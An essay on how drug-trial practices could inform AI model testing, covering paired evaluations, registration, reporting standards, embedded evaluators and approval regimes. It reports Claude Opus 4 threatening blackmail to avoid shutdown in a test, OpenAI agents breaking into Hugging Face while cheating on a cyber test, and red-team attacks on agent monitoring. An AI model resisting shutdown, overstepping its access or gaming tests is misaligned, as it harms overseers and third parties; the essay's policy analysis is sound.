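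AI developers could write similar plans for routine updates. A plan might allow changes in tone as long as the model's scores on refusal and hacking tests stayed within stated limits. Such a plan would work less well for a new general-purpose model, which has no single intended use and may gain unplanned abilities.

A carry-over rule for models would also have to specify exactly what was tested, including the version, its standing instructions, its tools and its safeguards. Each new version should be compared with the last fully tested version, not just the one before it. Otherwise, a developer allowed to skip full tests after any gain of up to one index point could cover the 11 points from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro in a dozen steps without repeating the full tests. The rule would also need to require new tests when outsiders found a much better scaffold, even if the developer had changed nothing.

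### Two versions, the same tasks

AI has a large advantage over medicine in retesting. A developer can keep an exact copy of the old model, give both versions the same tasks from the same starting point, and get the results of automated tests within days.

Testers can restore a practice network within minutes after a model wrecks it, then test the next model on the same network. Researchers can't reset a patient this way. Volunteers in the givinostat study took each treatment in turn, which let researchers compare the treatments' effects within the same person, but the volunteers had to wait a week between doses. That design also doesn't work for lasting harms, because someone who has a heart attack on one drug can't start the next with an undamaged heart.

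Using the same tasks also makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose that testers give an old and a new version the same 200 hacking tasks, with these results:

| | New version succeeds | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version succeeds | 60 | 5 |
| Old version fails | 15 | 120 |

The old version solved 65 tasks (32.5%) and the new one 75 (37.5%), a gain of five percentage points. If each version had attempted a different set of 200 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the gain would run from about −4 to 14 points, and the new version might have been worse. With identical tasks, the standard error depends on the tasks where the versions differed:

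standard error = √[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n

In this example, b is 15, the number of tasks that only the new version solved, c is 5, the number that only the old version solved, and n is 200. The standard error is 2.2 percentage points, which gives an interval from 0.7 to 9.3. The new version is probably better. Suppose the developer had promised beforehand to repeat its full tests unless it could rule out a gain of a certain size. It could skip the tests if that size were 10 points, but not if it were five. Staff can also read the transcripts of the 15 newly solved tasks to see what the model has learned to do.

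A model may succeed at a task once and fail the next time, so testers need to run each task several times. They also have to keep the tasks private. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an earlier audit that found researchers testing ChatGPT had exposed about 4.7 million benchmark samples to the models in a year. If a developer trains the next model on those samples, it may score higher because it has seen the answers.

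Studies that need human participants can't be repeated quickly. Another trial like Active Site's would take months, and participants who had learned to grow cells with one model would still know how when they tried the next. A comparison also misses changes that its tasks don't measure. OpenAI's tests of the April update, for example, looked good because none of them measured flattery.

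## Registration, full reporting and independent testing

Medicine's main remedies for hidden drug harms are registering trials before they start, reporting all their results, and letting people without a stake in the drug check those results. How much these measures would help in AI testing depends on why a danger stayed hidden.

### Suppressing a finding and not making one

A tester can suppress a finding or never make one. If a company's staff get a model to break into a practice network and the company leaves this out of its report, logs of the break-in still exist, and an investigator with the right to see them could find it. If the model never breaks in because elicitation was weak, there are no such logs. This can happen at an honest company that is short of time as well as at one that would rather not know.

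Drug companies can also avoid finding harms, for instance by keeping a trial short or leaving out frail patients. But when frail patients later take the drug and have heart attacks, hospitals record the heart attacks whether or not the company looked for them.

Let f be the chance that testers find a dangerous capability the model has, and r the chance that they report it if they find it. The chance that outsiders learn of the capability from the tests is then f × r. The figures below are invented.

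| Situation | f | r | Chance that outsiders learn of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light testing, selective reporting | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Light testing, full reporting | 20% | 100% | 20% |
| Thorough testing, selective reporting | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Thorough testing, full reporting | 80% | 100% | 80% |
| Full reporting, but testers try half as hard | 10% | 100% | 10% |

Registration and publication rules mostly raise r, but they could backfire, as the last row shows. If every success delays a release and brings awkward questions, a company can obey the reporting rule and still protect itself by testing less. A reporting rule for AI therefore needs to be paired with a rule about testing effort.

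### What registration fixes in a drug trial

If a sponsor runs five trials and publishes the two that went well, a public register lets readers see that three are missing. Registration also makes it harder to choose the main outcome after seeing the data. When a drug does nothing, each outcome has about a 5% chance of passing the usual significance test by luck. With 20 independent outcomes, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A sponsor who registered one main outcome in advance can't swap in a lucky one without readers noticing. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors has required registration as a condition of publication since 2005.

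A fixed protocol is a poor fit for capability testing because testers learn what to try as they go. For example, they might read the transcript of a failed attempt, see that the model forgot a password it had found, give it somewhere to keep notes, and run the test again. A protocol that forbade this change would weaken the test and make the model look safer. If the model succeeds only with the twentieth method, that success doesn't call for the suspicion that a positive result on the twentieth outcome would in a drug trial, because the model has still done the task.

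The freedom to keep trying makes it harder for testers to establish how a model tends to behave. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a dispute over tests for "scheming", where a model secretly acts against people's wishes. An AISI report criticised many of these tests for relying on anecdotes and lacking hypotheses and control conditions. In one well-known test, Anthropic's researchers gave models a fictional user's emails, and Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal his affair if he shut it down. The researchers had set out to produce blackmail and had blocked the model's other options one by one.

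Researchers who run such tests reply that extreme examples show what a model can do under specific circumstances. That is a fair defence of the claim that the model can blackmail someone, but it doesn't support a claim about how often it would. Estimating that requires knowing how many scenarios the researchers tried and discarded. Registration would help if testers had to state beforehand which of the two claims they were testing.

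### What testers could register instead

For dangerous capabilities, testers could register the minimum testing they will do and remain free to do more. A success would count however they reached it, but only attempts that met the registered minimum would count towards a claim that the model had failed. They would also record who they are worried about, when they will stop testing, what result matters and what the company will do if they get that result.

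Here is a specimen entry for an imaginary model.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim to test | A small criminal group can't use the model to take over a corporate network |
| Threat model | No specialist skills, $1,000 for computing, and a way round the model's refusals |
| Version | The dated version planned for release, without refusal training |
| Task | A private simulated network that a human expert has already shown to be breakable |
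| Minimum effort | 3,000 attempts with the best scaffold published by the starting date, each with up to 100 million tokens |
| Stopping rule | Stop after two takeovers. Otherwise finish all 3,000 attempts, and raise the token cap if the model is still making progress when it runs out |
| Threshold | Two takeovers, with an outsider ruling on any attempt that looks like cheating |
| Decision at the threshold | No release until an outside team has spent four weeks failing to get past the safeguards |
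| Decision below it | Release, then repeat the test after six months or when someone publishes a much better scaffold |

The number 3,000 comes from the threat model. Attempts capped at 50 million tokens cost AISI about $10 on average, so attempts with twice that cap might cost $20 each, and the criminals could make 50 of them with $1,000. If all 3,000 test attempts fail, the rule of three puts the success rate below 1 in 1,000. The criminals' chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts is then below 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%.

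If all 300 attempts in a test failed, the result would still be compatible with a success rate of up to 1%, which would give the criminals about a 39% chance of at least one success in 50 attempts. A reader could work this out from the entry before the test began and complain in time to change it.

More generally, to be 95% confident that an adversary's overall chance of success is below 5%, testers need about 58 failed attempts for every attempt the adversary can make. The specimen test would cost about $60,000. For a group with $100,000 to spend, testers would need about 290,000 failed attempts, at a cost of nearly $6 million, and a sensible developer would probably rely on safeguards instead of trying to prove that the model can't do the task. The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and that the adversary has no better method than the testers, which no number of repetitions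 can establish.

Naming the decision in advance stops a company from claiming, after a bad result, that the threshold was only a guideline. This would be a considerable change. SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risk management, reviewed 12 developers' safety frameworks in 2025 and found that most described their thresholds in terms such as "meaningful uplift" without specifying how much uplift would count.

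Some entries would be unsafe to publish because a detailed threat model could suggest ways to cause harm. The developer could file the entry with a regulator and publish only its cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from the text. If the developer later changed a word of the entry, the code would no longer match. Uplift trials with human participants need less adaptation. They estimate an average, so researchers can register a main outcome as a drug company would. Active Site did this for its laboratory trial.

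### Full reporting and the STREAM standard

A report that a model "did not reach the threshold" is nearly useless to a reader who doesn't know how hard the testers tried. AISI found that a larger token budget alone could turn failures into successes, and a reader can't allow for this if the report omits the budget.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), by McCaslin and colleagues, proposes a standard for reporting tests of models' chemical and biological abilities. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it because such reports often don't give third parties enough information to judge an evaluation's quality. STREAM stands for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports". Its first version has 28 criteria in six categories, with examples of excellent reporting. Developers can use it as a checklist, and outsiders can use it to grade published reports. McCaslin and colleagues expect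 to revise the standard as the science develops.

A developer could follow a reporting standard perfectly and still describe a weak test. Readers could at least see that the test was weak, which puts some pressure on the developer to do better next time, but only if competent people read the report before the model is replaced.

The SaferAI review indicates how much effort developers had promised. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median overall score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34%. These are some of the scores that bear on testing.

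| What the framework should commit to | Best score | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Justifying that elicitation is thorough enough | OpenAI, 90% | Anthropic and Microsoft 75%; five companies 0% |
| Allowing for later gains from fine-tuning and tools | Anthropic and Microsoft, 50% | Seven companies 10% or less |
| Repeating evaluations on a regular schedule | Anthropic, 100% | Seven companies 10% or less |
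| Letting outsiders replicate evaluations | Anthropic, 50% | OpenAI next, at 25% |
| Letting outsiders publish findings without interference | None above 0% | All 12 companies 0% |

The frameworks differed greatly on elicitation. OpenAI described several strategies in detail, while five companies showed no awareness that testers' methods should match what attackers can do. A score of 0% doesn't prove that a company tested badly, because Stelling and colleagues graded written commitments, which may not match practice. They also acknowledge that the scoring involved judgement and that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Still, an outsider can hold a company to a standard of effort only if the company has stated one.

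Fuller reporting can also expose weak reasoning from adequate data. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on AI speeding up AI research, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its model was used. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, the framing of its questions and people's poor record on similar surveys.

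According to *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR's earlier review drew on the public report, five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

### When publication helps attackers

Publishing a drug's harm usually protects people. A doctor who learns that rofecoxib causes heart attacks can prescribe something else, and hardly anyone can use the information to hurt a patient. But publishing exactly how testers got a model to plan an attack could help attackers as well as defenders. The FDA has a smaller version of this problem with opioid tablets, and it keeps the details of how to defeat their abuse deterrents off the label.

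Much of the information readers need is fairly harmless to publish. A developer can report the number of attempts, the token budget, the success rate and the skill of the testers without releasing a working prompt or the attack software. But criminals can use even the success rate alone to choose which model to try. Publishing the test tasks can also spoil the tests, because a developer may train later models on them.

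Outside testers have started to borrow a practice from computer security, in which researchers tell a software maker about a flaw and give it time to fix it before they publish. The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates models, applies this practice to security vulnerabilities in AI systems. These include the few most severe weaknesses in safeguards, such as "universal jailbreaks", which get round a model's refusals on almost any subject. The policy treats most problems with a model's behaviour separately, and it also aims to preserve Transluce's freedom to publish. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors also include time to fix findings before publication.

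Delaying publication of a method makes sense when the developer can fix the problem in the meantime. A developer may be able to block a jailbreak within days, but the underlying capability remains, and the developer can't repair copies of an open-weight model at all. In those cases, a month's delay gives defenders some time to prepare, but the method is just as useful to attackers afterwards.

Confidential disclosure to a regulator avoids part of the problem. The developer hands over complete transcripts, including the successful attacks, and the regulator's staff judge whether the testing was adequate. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that several developers already share many details of their evaluations with outside bodies such as national AI safety institutes. The same paper argues for more public detail, because a wider range of experts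 could then suggest better methods.

Confidentiality also leaves the public dependent on the regulator's reading of the results. The regulator needs staff who can tell a good scaffold from a bad one, and it has to tell the public what it concluded. The FDA reviewer's verdict on Study 329 did not help doctors who knew only the journal article. A regulator of AI tests could keep the transcripts secret and still publish its verdict, how much effort went into the test, and why it withheld the rest.

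Developers have commercial as well as security reasons for secrecy, and a reader can't tell whether a redacted line would have helped a terrorist or a competitor. So someone who has seen the line needs to be free to say whether the redaction was reasonable.

### What outside testers need

Publication rules can't make up for an experiment that nobody ran. People other than the developer have to test the model to fill that gap, and what they can find depends largely on the terms under which they test it.

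Independent testers need a version of the model that does not refuse requests, and enough computing power and tools to match the attackers they are simulating. If they want to learn why a model behaved as it did, they also need records of its training and conversations with the staff who trained it.

The time an independent investigation needs is easy to underestimate. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research investigated. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had six days on site in total. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents because there was so much material, though they described the agents as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

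Longer visits have produced useful results. METR lists two exercises in 2026, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which outsiders spent three weeks attacking the company's system for monitoring its own AI agents. They found several new vulnerabilities in each exercise.

Testers also have to be able to publish an unwelcome result. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR is unusually frank about how hard this is, saying that its need for good working relationships with companies affected the project's design and some of its judgements. It set a relatively high bar for which redactions it would contest, and it removed some interesting supporting details without telling readers that anything was missing. It also offered companies a "silent exit option", which readers know about only because METR disclosed it. If a company can leave an assessment without readers learning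 that it took part, the remaining results may look better than the full set would have, as when a sponsor publishes only its favourable trials.

### Anthropic's pledge

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. These "embedded evaluators" could watch a model's development instead of receiving the finished model for a few days.

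By mid-October, Anthropic had carried out much of the pledge with one evaluator. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They could not see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic said it could not veto METR's findings. It could require narrowly defined redactions, which METR could publicly question without revealing what they covered.

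Other evaluators at Anthropic have much less freedom. The company is developing three tiers of access, and METR has the highest. SecureBio is in the lowest tier and needs approval to publish, even though its subject is closest to the worst kinds of misuse. It is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic said it would consider expanding SecureBio's rights after the review.

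The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, a consulting firm whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture has more to lose from an angry client than a non-profit that funds its own work, though it may still do honest work. METR has raised commitments of about $71 million, but few other evaluators could expect to raise that much.

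### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's programme is narrower than Altman's promise. On 16 November the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study how AI models behave or work. The table draws on the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a detailed commentary on the announcement by the blogger thezvi.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limit |
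|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with OpenAI approving which staff they talk to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run, a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, and no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
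| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointing out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo Research, Apollo's staff have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that embedded evaluations have no settled standards yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

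The terms do leave the assessors some independence. OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to redact confidential information, but it can't ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the assessors' freedom to explain the limits of their work an essential part of the agreement. Readers of a drug trial would also benefit from a list of what the sponsor wouldn't let the investigators see.

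A larger gap for dangerous capability testing is that none of the four agreements is mainly about whether a skilled outsider could get more help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon than OpenAI's own testers did. METR's work will include some elicitation experiments, but OpenAI says the initial assessments focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. Those are serious subjects, especially after the break-in at Hugging Face. Thezvi adds that none of the agreements provides for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

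The promise of conversations with staff also depends on whether staff dare to talk. In October OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive company information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If so, evaluators will find it harder to get candid interviews, whoever is right about the firings.

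### Why developers limit access

Developers have good reason to limit outside evaluators' access, because criminals, governments and competitors would like to steal a refusal-free model and its training records. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its keys to public models in 2026 and later probed its public systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Theft is less likely when evaluators work on the developer's hardware at its offices, as METR does at Anthropic, and this arrangement does not limit what they can examine.

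Customers' private conversations and lawyers' advice also deserve protection, and an evaluator can often do without them. Trade secrets are a harder case. Reuters reports that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks. It also quotes a person familiar with past dealings who said the information companies most want to protect can be relevant to a model's risks. For example, how a company rewards its model during training may be both a commercial advantage and the reason the model cheats. Letting evaluators see such material but not publish it addresses the fear that competitors will read it, so that fear does not justify refusing evaluators access.

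According to Mother Jones, OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo Research on grounds of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection". Each of these grounds could be valid in a particular case, but together they are so broad that the arrangement works only if OpenAI rarely uses them or if Apollo Research's published list of refusals embarrasses the company.

### From invitation to audit

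All of these arrangements depend on the developers' consent. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's statement that its programme supports commitments under the White House accord of September 2026, but that accord is also voluntary. Developers choose their evaluators and can decline to renew an agreement that has gone badly for them.

An audit law, such as the one in Illinois, replaces the invitation with a legal duty. How much that adds depends on what the auditor has to check. In its 2025 framework, Anthropic already promised a third-party review about once a year, but Stelling and colleagues note that the review covered "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". An auditor with that remit can find that a company skipped a test it had promised, but would pass a company that promised only a weak test and ran it on time.

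The frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined had a median score of 18%, so most would give an auditor little to enforce. If a company registered a minimum effort, the auditor could check specifics such as whether the 3,000 attempts took place, whether the model had no refusals and whether the company followed the decision it had named. The auditor would still have to judge whether 3,000 was a sensible number, which would require people who could have run the test themselves.

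## Approval before release, monitoring and recall

An audit doesn't by itself keep a model off the market, even if it finds serious problems. A drug regulator can refuse to let a company sell a drug, so companies run the tests it wants. Most people who call for an "FDA for AI" want a government to have the same power over models.

### How the approval rule works

A regulator approves a drug if the benefits in trials outweigh the harms, watches what happens to patients afterwards, and withdraws the drug if the balance turns out to be wrong. In the simplest version, let b be the average benefit to a patient, p the chance of a serious harm, and h the size of that harm on the same scale as the benefit. The regulator approves if

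b > p × h

The number of patients doesn't appear because benefit and harm both grow in proportion to it. This proportionality lets a regulator reason from a few thousand trial patients to millions of later ones.

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call such a regime approval regulation. The regulator makes a firm test its product, then uses the data to decide whether the firm may go ahead. They argue that required testing and the power to refuse approval strengthen each other. Firms test more than they otherwise would, because the regulator is harder to satisfy than their own managers. New drugs also earn more than old ones, so even a rich company wants the regulator's goodwill for its next application.

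### The conditions behind it

Carpenter and Ezell set out the conditions under which approval before release can work, and compare drugs with frontier AI as it stood in 2024.

| Condition | Drugs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiable product | A molecule, which the law treats as a unit | Unclear what counts as a new product, since fine-tuning or a scaffold can change the risk |
| Identifiable firm | A sponsor that submits the application | A few well-known developers, but also many companies that adapt and deploy their models |
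| Measurable risk | Familiar harms, such as liver damage, counted in large samples | Harms that nobody has seen or imagined, with no agreed probabilities |
| Visible testing | Drugs under study have a registered status, and the regulator follows the trials | Developers share information unevenly and may not document some tests at all |
| Visible development | Insurers and licensed doctors make secret sales difficult | Small developers could work unnoticed, though large training runs need conspicuous amounts of computing power |
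| Enforceability | Authorities can punish a firm that sells an unapproved drug | Developers can move to countries with weaker rules |

They single out two obstacles: enforcing the rules and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk. They think the lack of indicators may matter most. Testers tend to study the dangers they have already thought of. For example, financial supervisors ran stress tests before the 2008 crisis, but none of their scenarios included enough damage from falling house prices.

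Some of this has improved since 2024. For example, AISI's cyber tests quantify an ability that would matter in a serious attack. But a time horizon in hours measures the model's ability, and a regulator would still have to guess how many deaths or how much financial damage it would lead to.

Carpenter and Ezell warn readers not to treat their list as an "impossibility result". Drug regulation also began without these conditions. The US law of 1906 let the government inspect and remove drugs only once they were on the market. Review before sale came in the 1930s, and a requirement to prove effectiveness in 1962. Europe's looser rules moved towards the American ones, so competition between countries did not weaken the standards.

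But that history took most of a century, and society could survive the early failures and learn from them. Carpenter and Ezell concede that learning by experience is a poor plan if the worst harms might come early and be hard to recover from.

### Harm to people who never used the product

With most drugs, the person who takes the risk is also the one who may benefit. Someone with bad arthritis can reasonably accept some danger to her heart in return for less pain, if she is told about the danger. The FDA can therefore often require a warning on the label instead of banning the drug, since the patient and her doctor have good reason to heed the warning.

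A warning label won't deter a criminal from using a model to attack a hospital, because he benefits from the attack while the patients are harmed. AI regulators therefore can't use remedies that depend on the user's own caution, and have to rely on safeguards or on limiting who gets access.

Drugs can also harm people who don't take them, as when overused antibiotics breed resistant bacteria, and some AI harms fall on the user. If a chatbot flatters a person in crisis into a bad decision, the drug regulator's inequality fits about as well as it does for a pill, but it fits misuse of AI models badly.

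Misuse also changes how the benefits compare with the harms. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model is worth $20 a month to each of 100 million people, or $24 billion a year, and the disaster people fear would cost $500 billion. The benefits outweigh the expected harm if the yearly chance of disaster is below 4.8%.

| Yearly chance of disaster | Expected harm per year | Verdict on $24 billion of benefit |
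|---|---|---|
| 1% | $5 billion | Approve |
| 4.8% | $24 billion | Break even |
| 10% | $50 billion | Refuse |

A drug trial estimates p from its own patients, but for an AI model nobody has data that could distinguish 1% from 10%, and the verdict depends on which is right. Even if the regulator knew that p was 1%, it would be accepting a risk to strangers so that many subscribers could each gain a little. Some people would object to that whatever the balance of harms and benefits. A fair assessment would also count benefits to outsiders, such as a hospital whose software is safer because a model found the flaws before attackers did.

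A country that refuses to approve a dangerous drug protects its own patients, but refusing a dangerous model doesn't protect its hospitals from someone abroad who uses it. Carpenter and Ezell therefore expect common international rules to be far more important for AI than for medicines.

### The studies that companies promised

Regulators often approve a drug on the condition that the company continues to study it. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of new drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, for which companies had committed to 85 further studies. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled 26 of these commitments (31%) and submitted another eight for the agency's review. Some of the remaining 51 (60%) may have had later deadlines, and the drugs from a single year are a small sample. Still, a regulator that approves a product on the condition of a later study may never receive it.

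This is presumably because the regulator has already granted the approval the company wanted. Its remaining threat is to withdraw the drug from patients who are using it, which it will be reluctant to do over late paperwork.

A five-year study of an AI model would be nearly useless because its users would have moved to other models by then. But frequent releases could help a regulator, because an AI developer would need another approval within months, whereas a drug company may not need one for years. A regulator with a veto could refuse to consider a developer's next model until the developer had delivered the promised study of the last one. This would not work under a voluntary system, where developers don't need the regulator's approval to release a model.

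Monitoring also takes people. Carpenter and Ezell point to banking, where US government agencies employed more than 60,000 examiners in 2022 and regulators receive hundreds or thousands of indicators on each bank every quarter. They found no comparable oversight of AI developers. Developers of hosted models keep detailed records of use, but too few outsiders have the right and the time to read them.

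### Switching off Claude Fable 5

Merck withdrew rofecoxib within a month of the decision to stop its trial. What took more than five years was establishing that there was a reason to withdraw it. So a quick recall helps less than one might think, because it shortens only the last part of the delay:

harm before removal ≈ harm per month × (months to notice + months to decide + months to remove)

Suppose a product seriously injures five people a month. If it takes 12 months for anyone to notice, two more to decide to withdraw it, and another to remove it from stores, the total is 75 injuries. Being able to switch the product off overnight would prevent five of them, while noticing the harm after six months instead of 12 would prevent 30.

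A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off overnight. In June 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, placed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls days after their launch. TechCentral reports that researchers at Amazon had got past one of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said they had only asked the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The model identified vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that less capable rival models could do the same, but it had to disable both models worldwide. It restored access two weeks later, after a negotiation that it said had no rules, protocol or playbook.

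A released model can be disabled, unlike a drug, but disabling it doesn't remove what people have already got from it. If somebody had used Fable 5 to write working attack software in its first few days, that software would still have worked after the model was disabled. And if the feared harm is a single catastrophe rather than a steady five injuries a month, all of it may happen before anyone notices.

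The suspension also shows how easily a government can cut off access to AI models on disputed evidence. Every customer lost access at once, including any who were using the models to repair their own software. The R Street Institute, a think tank, warned that the order had become "a standing policy tool" that officials could use against any company that became inconvenient. This is a problem even if the government acted in good faith, because there was no published test for when Anthropic's models would be suspended or restored. The FDA's request to withdraw Opana ER, by contrast, followed a vote by outside experts on the drug's benefits and risks.

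### When nobody can take the model back

If a developer has published a model's parameters, it cannot switch off other people's copies, so the number of months to remove in the formula above has no limit. Patients eventually use up or throw away a withdrawn drug, but a copied file can last indefinitely, and anyone who has it can make more copies.

Righetti, a senior author on the laboratory trial of novices, builds this difference into his proposal, written for METR, to run trials about twice a year. He accepts that a hosted model might run at a raised level of risk for a few months before trial results arrive, if misuse is unlikely, because the company can tighten the safeguards afterwards. He excludes releases that nobody can roll back, and cases where the stakes in the meantime are intolerable or the next trial is too far off. He adds that companies should build the safeguards beforehand.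 Filters against help with weapons likely took teams of engineers months to develop, so a company that starts only after bad results will have to leave the model exposed or withdraw it.

His argument is persuasive, and it means that the same test result can justify releasing a model as a hosted service but not releasing its weights. A regulator needs stronger evidence before an open-weight release because it can correct a mistaken decision only if the model is hosted.

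Someone could also steal a model before its release. Carpenter and Ezell observe that a failed drug usually sits on a shelf, and few people would want to steal it for other uses. A thief who copies an unreleased model, however, has the whole product. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether some models should need approval before a company trains them. A rule about release would also not prevent harm during testing, such as the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026.

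### Who would hold the veto

In October 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist and Nobel laureate, compared releasing an AI model to releasing a drug. Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI* reports him saying that drug companies have to do about $1 billion worth of work to convince the FDA, and that this "seems like the very least we should have for AI". He later told the Guardian that companies should give an independent authority "very good statistical evidence" that a model does more good than harm. In the same interview, quoted in Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'*, he accused the big technology companies of wanting AI to be treated the way thalidomide was, with lawsuits after the release.

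Hinton is right that a lawsuit comes too late for the people already harmed. But thalidomide had passed its routine tests on rodents, so a duty to test would have prevented the disaster only if someone had chosen a test that exposed the danger to embryos. An AI regulator would have the same problem of choosing the right test with every new model. Hinton also demands statistical evidence, but Carpenter and Ezell's main objection is that there are no large samples of AI catastrophes to analyze.

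Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, went further than Hinton, at least in his wording. He said the administration was considering a rule under which companies could release advanced models only once they were "proven safe", "just like an FDA drug". But the FDA approves drugs with known and sometimes fatal side effects when the benefits are large enough. Nobody could prove a general-purpose model literally safe, because failed attempts to misuse it don't rule out that a better attempt would succeed. The White House soon softened the remark. Its chief of staff, Susie Wiles, said that President Trump would empower innovators, "not bureaucracy", and Sriram Krishnan, the senior AI adviser until the end of June, told the Financial Times that "there will not be an FDA for AI".

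Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers the approach of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft designs and can ground aircraft already in service. In a June essay he called for a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models. The draft bill that Anthropic later shared with members of Congress is much narrower. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Commerce Department could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington. It would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

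This reverses the burden of proof. A drug company has to convince the FDA before it can sell a drug, but Anthropic's bill would require the government to convince a judge before stopping anything. This would make another overnight suspension much harder, which is an advantage to anyone who thinks the June order was a mistake. But if nobody can measure the risk well, the side with the burden of proof will usually lose, and under the bill that would be the government.

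Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published his plan about a month after the Fable 5 suspension. He wants a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which is funded by the American securities industry and polices it under government oversight. AI developers would fund the new body, but most of its board would be independent. It would test models for cyber and biological abilities and for deception. At first, developers would voluntarily submit models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, every model, open or closed, would have to pass them to enter the US market, whatever its country of origin.

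The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the plan within a day, as did the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who has campaigned for such testing since 2023. In *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI*, Marcus still wants the tests to be compulsory, transparent and independent. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, is less impressed. He says a process confined to the companies "solves the companies' problems while giving governments cover", and notes that comparable international bodies in finance worked because breaking their rules carried real penalties.

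Thirty days is long enough for automated tests with large token budgets, but too short for a study like Active Site's, which took a year of preparation and eight weeks of laboratory work by novices. Hassabis would also give open and closed models the same review, although a mistake about an open model is permanent. And he doesn't explain how a US-based body would get Chinese developers to submit their models, some of which anyone can download.

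### Delay and incumbents

The argument against requiring approval is that patients die while they wait for drugs. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* notes that the FDA approved the beta-blocker propranolol in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. The essay cites estimates that this and related delays caused thousands of deaths a year. It argues that officials are blamed for drugs that kill people but not for the "invisible graveyard" of people whom a delayed drug would have saved. Drugs take 10 to 15 years to develop and register, while AI models are often released and replaced within 10 to 15 months.

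The point about officials' incentives applies to any agency with a veto. The comparison of delays is weaker, because a patient who couldn't get propranolol might have had no good alternative, whereas someone waiting for a new model still has the previous one. A 30-day review delays the improvement between the two by a month, though that loss could be considerable if the new model finds software flaws that defenders urgently need to repair. A review lasting years would cause a greater loss, and an agency that starts with 30-day reviews may later lengthen them.

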